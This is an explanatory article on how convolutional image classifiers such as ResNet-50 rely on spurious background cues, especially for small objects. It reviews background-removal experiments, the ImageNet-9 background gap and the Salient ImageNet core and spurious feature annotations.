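# Spurious features and object size in convolutional image classifiers

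## How a convolutional network turns an image into a label

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one name from a fixed list, such as "snorkel", "canoe" or "golden retriever". For most of the 2010s the best classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which build a description of a picture by applying small pattern detectors at every position. Photographs of a given object tend to share a setting, so a network can reach the right name from the setting instead of the object. Researchers call such cues spurious features, and many suspect that they matter most when the object takes up little of the picture.

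Most of the work on this question uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that takes its categories from WordNet, a hierarchical database of words. The full collection held about 14 million images in 2014. Classifiers usually learn from a subset, the 1,000 classes of an annual competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and each has exactly one label, whatever else it shows. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), "trained on ImageNet" generally means trained on the 2012 version of this subset, whose classes include 118 dog breeds.

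### From pixels to a name

The usual example is ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Its input is a square of 224 × 224 pixels cut from a photograph, with three numbers (red, green and blue) for each pixel.

The first layer has 64 filters, each a 7 × 7 window of weights with one set for each colour. The network lays the window over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, so the sum is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Then it moves the window two pixels along (a "stride" of 2) and repeats. The result is a 112 × 112 grid with 64 numbers at every position. A step called max pooling then keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, again at stride 2, which reduces the grid to 56 × 56.

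The next layers form sixteen blocks of three convolutions each, grouped into four stages. Each block adds the result of its convolutions to its input, so it only has to learn a correction to that input. This correction is the "residual" in the network's name, and the design made very deep networks much easier to train. Between layers, the network sets negative values to zero. Without a non-linear step like this, the convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation. The grid gets coarser from stage to stage, while the description at each position gets richer. The receptive field in the table is the side length, in pixels, of the square of the input that can influence one value on the grid.

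| Step | Grid | Features per position | Pixels between positions | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 2 | 7 |
| Max pooling | 56 × 56 | 64 | 4 | 11 |
| Stage 1 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 | 35 |
| Stage 2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 | 99 |
| Stage 3 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 16 | 291 |
| Stage 4 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 32 | 483 |

After the last stage there are 49 positions with 2,048 features at each. Global average pooling takes the mean of every feature over the 49 positions, which leaves a list of 2,048 numbers. Write z(c) for the mean of feature c. The final layer computes a score for each class k,

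s(k) = b(k) + Σ w(k, c) · z(c),

where the sum runs over all 2,048 features, w(k, c) is the weight that links feature c to class k, and b(k) is a constant. A function called softmax turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

Averaging and weighting are both linear, so their order doesn't matter. Applying the class weights at each of the 49 positions and then averaging the 49 local scores gives the same result. The architecture therefore gives every local score the same weight, 1/49, whether its position lies on the object or beside it. A tiny object covers few positions, so the scores from the other positions can outweigh the object's.

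Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the weights that give the lowest average error on the training set. The error on one image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This error is 0 when p = 1, about 0.7 when p = 0.5, and 4.6 when p = 0.01. He and colleagues adjusted the weights after every batch of 256 images, for up to 600,000 batches, or about 120 passes through the 1.28 million training images. The error depends only on the probability given to the correct label, not on which part of the image the network used as evidence, so if water lowers the error on photographs of snorkels, training will strengthen the link from water to "snorkel".

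### How much of the image one feature depends on

A value at a grid position over the object can also depend on pixels outside the object if its receptive field, the region of the input that can affect it, extends that far. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a formula for the field's size. The side starts at one pixel, and each layer adds its window side minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. Two 3 × 3 convolutions in a row make a 5 × 5 field, and three make 7 × 7. Strides make the field grow faster, because a step on a coarse grid spans many input pixels. The field is 483 pixels on a side for ResNet-50, or 427 for the version in the PyTorch library, which applies its strides at a different point in the block. Both exceed the image's 224-pixel side, so in principle a value anywhere on the final grid can draw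 on practically the whole image.

In practice, some pixels inside the field affect the output much more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence as the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, or how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. They named the region of non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. It is smaller than the theoretical receptive field because pixels near the centre have more routes to the output than pixels near the edge. With three 3 × 3 layers, the pixel at the centre of the 7 × 7 field has 49 routes to the output, while a pixel in the corner has one.

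With more layers, the distribution of influence approaches a Gaussian, for the same reason that the sum of many dice does. For n layers of k × k windows with stride 1 and equal weights, its standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12) pixels, and the theoretical field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. Ten layers of 3 × 3 windows give a standard deviation of 2.6 pixels and a theoretical field 21 pixels wide. Forty layers give 5.2 and 81. The width of the effective field grows only with the square root of depth, so the fraction of the theoretical width it covers shrinks as 1/√n.

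The derivation needs simplifying assumptions, such as random weights, that do not hold for a trained network. Luo and colleagues found that training widens the effective field. In a residual network for labelling street scenes, with a theoretical field of 505 pixels, the effective field's diameter grew from about 100 pixels to about 150. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, measured a family of networks already trained on ImageNet. The effective fields fitted the bell curve well but did not follow the square-root law. ResNet-152 has more than three times the theoretical field of ResNet-50, but its effective field was no wider.

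Larger windows did widen the effective field. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) compared networks on images enlarged to 1,024 pixels a side and measured how large a central rectangle must be to hold half of all the influence on the central position. The rectangle covered 3.2% of the image for ResNet-101 and 43.2% for a network with windows of up to 31 × 31. *UniConvNet* (2025) combines windows of 7, 9 and 11 pixels to widen the field. The older account still holds for ResNet-50. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) measured that network's effective field over 5,000 photographs and found that it slightly more than doubles from one stage to the next, roughly in step with the coarsening of the grid.

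Even the effective receptive field is large compared with a small object. Kim and colleagues' fit for ResNet-50 has a standard deviation of about 63 pixels. If an object 56 pixels square is centered on the central position of the final grid, the fit implies that only about 14% of the influence on that position comes from inside the object's square. This figure is rough, because the fit averages over many photographs and the pattern of influence differs between them. Still, a feature value at a small object's position partly describes the object's surroundings, even before global average pooling mixes in the other 48 positions.

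### Core and spurious features

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) distinguishes core features from spurious ones. A core feature is a visual feature that is part of the object named by the label. A spurious feature is not part of the object but tends to appear with it, and so helps to predict the label. In a photograph of a swimmer labelled "snorkel", for example, the tube and mouthpiece are core features, while the swimmer's face and the blue water are spurious features because they appear in many pictures of snorkels without being part of the snorkel. The core region is the set of pixels that show the labelled object. Annotators or software mark it with a box, an outline or a soft mask, which gives each pixel a degree of membership.

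Whether a feature is spurious or core depends on the class. Singla and colleagues show a feature that responds to mountains, which is spurious for the ibex, the marmot and the ski but core for "volcano" and "valley". A spurious feature can still be useful. A flame is not part of a matchstick, but it is decent evidence that one is there, particularly when the glare hides the stick. Spurious features become a problem when the setting changes and the network still relies on them, as with a snorkel on a shop shelf.

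Ordinary accuracy, the percentage of test images a classifier labels correctly, does not show which kind of feature the classifier used. Suppose that 95 of every 100 snorkel photographs show a face in water. One classifier relies on the tube and fails to detect it in five of every 100 photographs. Another ignores the tube and labels an image "snorkel" whenever it detects a face in water. Both label 95 of the 100 correctly. Photographs from other classes would expose the second classifier only if they contained faces in water and no snorkel, and such photographs become rarer as the combination of cues becomes more specific. New test images do not help if they come from the same source as the training images, because whatever accompanies an object in training also accompanies it in the test. This is the case for ImageNet, whose validation and test sets were created by nearly the same procedure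 as its training set, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out.

In 2011 the competition's organizers added a task in which a system had to draw a box around the object as well as name it, to test whether it had learned the object's appearance "rather than its image context", in the words of Russakovsky and colleagues. A correct box is good evidence that a system can find the object, but it doesn't show which pixels produced the name. To find that out, researchers have to separate the object from its usual background, by hiding the snorkel and keeping the water or hiding the water and keeping the snorkel.

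### Stating an object's size

The object share is the area of the core region divided by the area of the whole image. Many papers use the area of the bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around the object, because ImageNet supplies boxes for all its validation images. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025), for example, divides the box's area by the image's area and averages the result over a class. Other papers count only the pixels inside the object's outline. Linear scale is the object's side length divided by the image's side length, which is roughly the square root of the object share.

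| Object in a 224 × 224 image | Linear scale | Object share (box) |
|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 0.25 | 6.25% |
| 84 × 84 | 0.375 | 14.1% |
| 112 × 112 | 0.5 | 25% |

An object of half the width thus has a quarter of the share, and a paper that speaks of "half-size" objects may mean either. (All of these are small by ImageNet's standards, where the average box covers about half the picture.)

An object's share of the image can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by its box or its outline. A ball fills 79% of its box. A snorkel tube eight pixels thick, lying diagonally across a 56 × 56 box, fills about a fifth of it, so its share is 6.25% by the box and not much over 1% by the outline. For thin objects, a box also counts much background as core region. Cropping changes the share too. An object 82 pixels square in a 500 × 375 photograph has a share of 3.6%. The usual test procedure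 shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224 × 224, where the same object has a share of 6.25%. Class averages need care because the square root of an average share is not the average linear scale.

An object's size can affect a network's output even when the background offers no cue. Scale-sensitivity is the change in output when the same object appears at a different size. Convolution makes a network somewhat less sensitive to an object's position, because the same filters run at every position, but it gives no comparable protection against resizing. If a snorkel doubles in size, a window that used to span the tube now covers half its width. The network has to learn what objects look like at different sizes from its training images. Kaiming He and colleagues added some of this variety by randomly resizing each training photograph so that its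 shorter side was between 256 and 480 pixels, then cropping a square from it. This varies an object's linear scale by a factor of nearly 1.9.

A scale-sensitive network might fail to recognize a small snorkel against a blank wall, even though the image contains no spurious feature. Another network might recognize snorkels at any size but still label every face in water "snorkel". Shrinking the object in an ordinary photograph makes the core features smaller and also fills more of the image with background, so either change could cause a drop in accuracy.

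## What classifiers can do with backgrounds alone

The most direct way to find out what a network has learned from an object's surroundings is to remove the object and test whether the network still predicts the correct label. The network's local scores are less conclusive because scores at background positions can also reflect the object. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) examined class scores at each position of the final grid, before averaging. Some of the classifiers were vision transformers, a newer kind of network in which any position can use information from any other. In two of them, background positions predicted the correct class at rates of 89.2% and 90.3%. When the object was removed, the scores for its class at those positions dropped, which indicates that much of the apparent background evidence had come from the object.

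### Training on photographs without their objects

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, removed the objects from both the training and test images. They used AlexNet, the eight-layer convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Of the 1.28 million training images, 544,539 had bounding boxes. They tested on the 50,000 validation images.

They made three new training sets from these images. For the object set, they cropped each image to the smallest rectangle that held all its bounding boxes. For the background set, they painted every bounding box black. They dropped training images from this set if the object's box covered more than half the picture, which left 289,031, but they kept every test image, even those that were almost entirely black. The hybrid set combined the object crops with the uncropped images that had no boxes. They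 trained one AlexNet on each set and one on the ordinary images.

The background network's top prediction among 1,000 classes was correct for 14.41% of the test images. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 29.62% of them. Random guessing would give 0.1% and 0.5%.

Zhu and colleagues also tested every network on every kind of image. The table gives the percentage of first guesses that were right.

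| Trained on | Whole images | Objects only | Backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 58.19 | 50.73 | 3.83 |
| Objects only | 33.42 | 60.82 | 1.44 |
| Backgrounds only | 4.26 | 1.69 | 14.41 |
| Hybrid set | 52.89 | 61.29 | 3.48 |

The 14.41% figure is a lower bound on how much the background reveals about the label, since a better network might extract more. The 3.83% figure is an ordinary classifier's accuracy when the object is covered (ablated). This is 38 times the chance rate, so ordinary training taught the network something about backgrounds, but far less than it could have learned from them. The comparison is slightly biased against the ordinary network, which saw no black rectangles in training and may have made errors because of them.

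The object network lost 27 points when tested on whole images, while the ordinary network lost only about 7 on cropped objects. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the object network had learned very little about context and that the unfamiliar backgrounds disrupted its predictions. The network had not learned to ignore backgrounds because it had never seen them in training.

The image patches that most strongly activated the object network's filters were often specific to a few classes, such as a dog's face or the front of a shop. The background network had filters for more general scenery, such as an outdoor view common to jetties, viaducts and space shuttles. Such scenery narrows the possible labels but doesn't identify the right one, which fits the large difference between first-guess and five-guess accuracy.

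To compare the network with people, Zhu and colleagues merged the 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones, because most people cannot keep 1,000 categories in mind. Volunteers familiar with the 127 classes looked at 256 images, spent about two minutes on each and gave five guesses.

| 127 classes | AlexNet, first guess | People, first guess | AlexNet, five guesses | People, five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
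| Backgrounds only | 41.65% | 18.36% | 73.79% | 39.84% |
| Objects only | 75.32% | 81.25% | 93.87% | 95.83% |

With 256 images, the human scores for first guesses have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The network's lead on backgrounds is much larger than that, but people's lead on objects is only slightly larger. The network had also trained on hundreds of thousands of blacked-out pictures from the same source as the test. The volunteers presumably had no such practice, yet they still did far better than chance, which would be roughly 1%. The result is good evidence that ImageNet's backgrounds contain a great deal of information that people don't normally use. It is weaker evidence for Zhu and colleagues' interpretation that people and networks recognize things in different ways.

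Zhu and colleagues sorted the test images into ten overlapping groups with object shares, which they call foreground ratios, of at most 10%, at most 20%, and so on. The background network was more accurate on the groups with small objects, whereas the other three networks were more accurate on the groups that included larger ones.

This is partly because a small box leaves more of the picture visible, and the background network's average of 14.41% includes test images with hardly any background left. But small objects may also belong to classes with distinctive settings. A ping-pong ball is nearly always near a table and a bat, while dogs appear in many settings. Sorting photographs by how much of the image the object fills cannot separate these two explanations, because the classes change along with the sizes.

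The ordinary network's weaker results on small objects are just as ambiguous, because either sensitivity to object size or a misleading background could cause them. Separating the two causes requires other experiments, such as graying out the object in classes where it is usually small, or pasting the same object at several sizes.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

An ordinary photograph usually shows an object in its usual setting. Removing either the object or the background shows how well a classifier can do with the other alone, but not which one it follows when the two suggest different classes. To test this, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built the ImageNet-9 dataset by cutting objects out of their photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds.

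"Noise or Signal: The Role of Image Backgrounds in Object Recognition" groups 370 ImageNet classes under nine headings from WordNet: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The headings are broad because too few images in the original classes had bounding boxes. Each heading has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, all with exactly one box. The paper uses GrabCut, a program that traces an outline inside a box, to cut out the objects. Bad cut-outs were removed from the test set by hand.

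| Variant | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | Kept |
| Only-BG-B | Box painted black | Kept |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with copies of a strip of background | Kept |
| No-FG | Outline painted black | Kept |
| Only-FG | Kept | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Kept | From an image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Kept | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Kept | From an image of the next class on the list |

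The backgrounds for the three mixed variants come from Only-BG-T, so no trace of the original object should remain. Xiao and colleagues used simple tiling instead of filling the holes with a neural network, because such a network may have learned its own associations. For example, it might fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect. They also assembled IN-9L, a training set with about four times as many images, including those without bounding boxes.

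Networks trained only on backgrounds again did much better than chance, which is 11.1% with nine classes. A ResNet-50 trained on Only-BG-T correctly labelled 50.25% of Only-BG-T test images and 49.06% of the original photographs. One trained on No-FG correctly labelled 70.91% of No-FG test images, but the black patch in those images has the object's shape, which is a core feature.

A plain rectangle where the object used to be can help a classifier identify the object. Xiao and colleagues tested a network that had trained on objects against black, and so had never seen a natural background, on the two background-only variants with boxes. It scored about 23%. They attribute this to the size of the box, which is still recognizable after the object is removed. The black rectangles in Zhu and colleagues' experiment provide the same information, so some of the 14.41% probably comes from the size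 and shape of the hole rather than the scenery.

The main measure in *Noise or Signal* avoids this problem, because the object stays in the picture:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images both contain a pasted object with rough edges and leftover traces of its old surroundings. They differ in whether the new background suits the object's class. Subtracting accuracy on Mixed-Rand from accuracy on Original, rather than from accuracy on Mixed-Same, would count accuracy lost to cutting and pasting as reliance on background.

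The table shows the results, in percent, for four copies of ResNet-50 with different training.

| Trained on | Original | Only-BG-T | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 96.2 | 17.8 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| IN-9L | 96.3 | 43.6 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
| ImageNet-9, Original | 86.0 | 40.5 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 20.2 |
| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 14.6 | 71.3 | 71.5 | −0.2 |

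The network trained on IN-9L correctly classified 96.3% of ordinary photographs. Cutting out the object and pasting it onto another suitable background lowered its accuracy by 6.4 points, and using an unsuitable background lowered it by a further 14.3 points. It scored 71.2% on Mixed-Next, where all the backgrounds for a given object class come from the same wrong class.

The network trained on all of ImageNet has a gap less than half as large. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training images could explain the difference. Finer classes might force a network to attend to the object, but training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, with the same images, shrank the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Adding more training images hardly changed it, and they left the cause of the difference open.

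The two networks are almost equally accurate on random backgrounds, at 76.3% and 75.6%. The difference in their gaps comes mainly from Mixed-Same, where the IN-9L network gains more from a suitable background. The ImageNet network's narrower gap therefore reflects less help from good backgrounds rather than much better recognition on bad ones.

Training on Mixed-Rand, where the background is unrelated to the label, closed the gap completely, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. Some of that loss may be due to training on rough cut-outs. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) later used better cut-outs, varied the object's size and position, and mixed the recombined pictures with ordinary ones during training. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet then rose from 78.3% to 78.8%, and the background gap narrowed for the transformers tested. A classifier can therefore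 become less dependent on backgrounds without losing accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Tests with random backgrounds measure the average case. To find the worst case, Xiao and colleagues searched for a background that would make the network label each object as the background's class. They found one for 87.5% of the objects (rounded to 88% in the 2021 conference version). The most effective insect background caused the network to label 52% of the objects from other classes as "insect", though most insect backgrounds did so far less often. The 87.5% figure is a poor guide to how often a classifier will fail in ordinary use, because the search allowed many attempts per object and needed only one success. It does show that, for most objects, a clearly visible object did not guarantee the right label.

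Their estimate that about 35% of images need their background is probably too high. It counts images that the network trained on Original classified correctly as whole photographs but incorrectly in Mixed-Rand. Some of those failures must come from the pasting, since the same network's accuracy fell from 86.0% on whole photographs to 73.8% on Mixed-Same. The network got the object right on a random background but was misled by the real one in only about 3% of images, so the backgrounds in ImageNet-9's own photographs helped far more often than they hurt.

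### Do more accurate networks use the background less?

Xiao and colleagues concluded that more accurate networks tend to depend less on backgrounds. They compared pretrained ImageNet networks and found that as ImageNet accuracy rose, the gap between accuracy on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand tended to shrink, meaning that better networks were less easily misled by backgrounds. Accuracy on backgrounds alone also rose, though more slowly than accuracy on the mixed images, so the better networks were extracting more information from backgrounds.

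Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have smaller gaps, but the trend is loose. MobileNet-v3, a small network with 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet, had a gap of 13.6 points. EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 77.2% and 77.6%, but their gaps were 11.9 and 6.0 points. The two most accurate networks in the comparison had gaps of 8.7 and 7.8 points, both wider than ResNet-50's.

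In the same year, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues found a similar pair of trends with a different method in *Time for a Background Check!* (2020). They tested 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet validation images. One test covered the object with a white patch, and the other kept the object but replaced its background with plain white or a texture.

| Network | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy with the object covered |
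|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.3% | 0.89% |
| MobileNet-v3 | 76.5% | 0.93% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.7% | 1.55% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 81.7% | 2.28% |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 83.6% | 3.78% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x48d) | 87.4% | 5.88% |

The strongest network classified images correctly from the background alone more than six times as often as the weakest. Stronger networks also lost less accuracy when the background changed. These results, on the full set of 1,000 labels, support both parts of Xiao and colleagues' finding.

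It is less certain that backgrounds explain all of the increase in the last column. Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that ImageNet's boxes sometimes miss part of what they should cover, such as a few of the ants in a picture of many. They therefore compare networks with each other, assuming that a bad box affects all of them. But a stronger network is more likely to recognize an ant left outside the boxes, so such misses could explain part of the increase.

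The choice of replacement background also affects accuracy. On VOC12, another dataset of photographs, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% with white backgrounds and to 46% with textures. Both replacements removed the usual setting, so most of the difference between 75% and 46% must come from the textures themselves, which may clutter the image or mislead the classifier. A single drop in accuracy can therefore combine the effects of losing a helpful cue and adding a harmful one.

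Sehwag and colleagues removed every image in which the object covered less than 5% of the area, as in the class "ping-pong ball". Most networks still labelled these images correctly with the object masked, and most failed with only the object visible. The percentages in the table therefore leave out the images in which the background mattered most. Sehwag and colleagues report the results for the excluded images only in passing and without figures, but the pattern is what one would expect if networks rely more on the background when the object is small.

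Newer designs have not removed the gap. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) found that a vision transformer coped better with changed backgrounds on ImageNet-9 than BiT, a large convolutional network, but worse than the older ResNet-50. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) tested three vision transformers that had learned from pictures and their captions, training only a final linear layer on the original ImageNet-9 images. All three scored between 96% and 97% on unmodified photographs, with background gaps of 12.1, 11.1 and 11.3 points. The closest comparison from 2020 is the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L, which also learned the nine classes directly and had a modestly larger gap of 14.3 points.

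### Is it an error to use context?

All of these experiments treat a label that changes with the background as a fault. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object that researchers too readily call every link between an object and its setting "spurious" and then try to suppress it. In one of their examples, a classifier labels a cropped object "plug" but correctly labels it "car" when given the whole scene. Identifying a particular dog may require seeing its owners, and a bear whose facial markings are half hidden is easier to identify if the surroundings are visible.

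In other cases, context causes errors. The same classifier labels an apple correctly with 99% confidence when the picture is cropped to the apple, but labels it a tennis ball when given the whole picture. Relying on a snowy background could likewise lead a classifier to label a cheetah photographed after a rare snowfall in South Africa as a snow leopard.

People use context too, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. Its examples of context bias include a classifier that detects keyboards by nearby monitors, or frisbees by people, who are larger and easier to detect. *Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural network* reports that electrical activity in the human brain during the first tenth of a second reflects an object's background more than its category, and that the early layers of a network show the same pattern. Xiao and colleagues say that a background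 can be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted.

There is some direct evidence that backgrounds add useful information. When Zhu and colleagues gave each test image's object to the hybrid network and its background to the background network, then added the two networks' scores, accuracy rose from 61.29% to 62.52%. Without the boxes, using 100 automatically proposed regions per image, combining the hybrid network with the ordinary one gave 60.36%, against 58.19% for the ordinary network alone.

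Janouskova and colleagues doubt that the second result shows a benefit from modelling object and context separately, because averaging many predictions usually improves accuracy by itself. Zhu and colleagues had already averaged the ordinary network's output over 100 crops of each image, and its accuracy did not improve. This rules out the extra crops as the cause, but combining two separately trained networks could still explain the gain.

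Probability theory helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a classifier has to decide between "fish" and "insect", that both are equally common, and that object and background are independent pieces of evidence once the class is fixed. Then

odds of fish = (odds from the object) × (odds from the background).

If a large, clear fish favours "fish" by 1,000 to 1 and a leafy background favours "insect" by 50 to 1, the combined odds are 20 to 1 for "fish". If the fish is so small and blurred that it favours "fish" by only 10 to 1, the combined odds are 5 to 1 for "insect". The same sound reasoning gives both results, so even an ideal classifier would rely more on the background when the object is small and hard to make out. This greater reliance is therefore not in itself a defect.

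The figure of 50 to 1 can be wrong, because it comes from the training photographs and holds only where leaves and insects keep appearing together. In Mixed-Rand the background is random, so the correct odds from it are 1 to 1, and a classifier that keeps using 50 to 1 will make avoidable mistakes. Whether using context is legitimate therefore depends on where the classifier will be used. Water is reasonable evidence of a duck in a bird guide for walkers, but not in a system that has to recognize objects in edited or generated pictures.

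Defenders of the background tests judge a classifier by whether it keeps the same label when the context changes but the object remains easy to recognize. By that standard, a classifier may use water to choose between two blurred shapes, but it should label a sharp picture of a dog "dog" on any background. People can easily recognize the objects in most ImageNet photographs, and Xiao and colleagues therefore argue that their networks appear to rely on backgrounds more than people do. This comparison is an inference, because they did not test people on Mixed-Rand.

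In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) test the complementary case, in which the object is absent. They agree that not every spurious feature is harmful, and call one harmful only if it can trigger the label in such images. Their example is the hummingbird feeder, which is at least partly visible in about 30% of ImageNet's training images of hummingbirds. Four classifiers labelled pictures of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird", and pictures of bees on a feeder received the same label. The second mistake can't be defended as a use of helpful context, because "bee" is also an ImageNet class and the bees are in plain view.

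Both tests require someone to decide what a changed answer means. *DECAF* (You, 2026) examined this problem with 72 networks on ImageNet-9. Its method shows a network the same object on two backgrounds, sharpens both pictures step by step from a common blur, and records how much the probability of the correct class differs between them at each step. Networks with nearly the same total difference behaved quite differently. Some lost confidence in the right answer or dropped it, some switched to the class of the new background, and others ended up with almost the same probability on both backgrounds but changed their answer when the background was blurred or noisy. The total difference identified the right kind of behaviour in only 35.0% of matched cases, about what guessing among the three would give. Separating the differences by their direction and by whether they lasted raised this to 96.4%.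 The background gap has the same limitation, because it counts wrong answers without distinguishing a network that has adopted the background's class from one that is merely confused.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings, then tested CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions, on the edited images. Accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, but a few classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. They also masked groups of similar patches to find out which parts of an image had produced each answer. By this measure, background regions accounted for only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while 46.6% were confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang. These percentages leave out correct answers that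 depended on the background. For example, CLIP correctly labelled a photograph of a water ouzel, a small bird that lives by streams, because of the surrounding water.

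## Sorting a network's features into object and surroundings

Masking or swapping a whole background can show that a classifier relies on the surroundings, but not whether it relies on water, twigs or a person's hand. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for these separate cues inside a network by picking out the features that contributed most to each class and asking people whether each one showed part of the object. The method doesn't need a list of suspected cues, so it can also find unexpected ones.

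### From a feature to a verdict

The features come from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Adversarial training slightly alters each training image in the way that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered image correctly. The trained network is less accurate on ordinary photographs, but its features more often respond to things people can see and name, such as flowers or water.

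The features are the 2,048 numbers left after global average pooling. For class k, the importance of feature c is

importance(k, c) = w(k, c) · m(k, c),

where w(k, c) is again the feature's weight for the class, and m(k, c) is the feature's average value over the training images that the network assigns to the class. The product is the feature's average contribution to the class score. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important features for each class, because inspecting all 2,048 for every class would take far too long.

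To make a feature visible, they chose the five images with the highest values for that feature among those the network assigned to the class. For each image, they made a heatmap, called the feature's activation map, by taking the feature's 7 × 7 grid of values from before averaging, rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, and stretching the grid to the size of the image. The map sometimes covers two things at once, such as a cougar and some wires in one picture. For these cases they added a "feature attack", a copy of the image altered in 25 steps to increase the feature's value. The attack on the cougar picture made it clear that the feature responded to the wires.

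Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair of class and feature. They read a definition of the class, looked at three more photographs of the object, and decided whether the highlighted area showed the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as spurious for the class if at least three workers chose "separate object" or "background", and as core if at least three chose the main object.

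The wording of the question affected workers' answers. An early version defined a spurious feature as anything one could remove without changing the label, so workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious because a dog is recognizable without them. In the final version, workers were asked whether the feature was part of the object.

Singla and Feizi covered 232 classes, chosen from those with the highest and the lowest accuracy. In 2022, Singla and colleagues added the other 768. Of the 5,000 pairs, the workers judged 4,370 core and 630 spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15 of those, which leaves 342 classes with features of both kinds. (An appendix gives 324, apparently with two digits swapped.) *Hard ImageNet*, by Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, lists the 15: dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal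 bar, patio, hockey puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel. The object takes up little of the picture in most of these classes.

The count of 630 is probably too low. In the first 232 classes, spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so a longer list for each class would probably have included more of them. The method also misses cues that have no particular location in the image, such as a person's gender.

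A core or spurious label based on five images is of little use if the feature responds to something different in other images. For each feature, Singla and colleagues therefore took the 260 training images of the class with the highest feature values, about a fifth of the class, and showed workers heatmaps for 15 of them. For 4,763 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs (95.26%), most workers said that the heatmaps all marked the same thing. The rate was 96.48% for core features and 86.83% for spurious ones.

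The activation maps can then serve as soft masks. The Salient Imagenet website has 6,405,835 of them, or five for each of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images. The check covered only the top 260 images for each feature, so the other masks may be worse.

### Adding noise to one cue at a time

Singla and Feizi tested whether an ordinary classifier uses a cue by adding random noise to the area under the cue's mask and measuring the loss of accuracy. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, which left the pictures recognizable. They preferred noise to black patches, which the classifiers had never seen in training.

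An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.4% of training photographs of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise separately to the two spurious features, which mark surroundings such as water, lowered its accuracy by 41.5 and 46.2 points. Noise on any of the three core features, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In this first study, 93 classes had a spurious feature. For 34 of them, noise on a spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one core feature did.

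This comparison is flawed because the surroundings usually cover more of the picture than a bird's head and so receive more noise in total. Singla and Feizi repeated the test with stronger noise on the core features, so that both regions received about the same total amount. They report similar trends, but their figures for individual birds are mixed. The table gives the accuracy lost, in points.

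| Class | Noise on a spurious feature | Noise of the same strength on a core feature | Same total noise on the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 46.2 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Ostrich | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Coucal | 27.7 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| Jacamar | 21.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |

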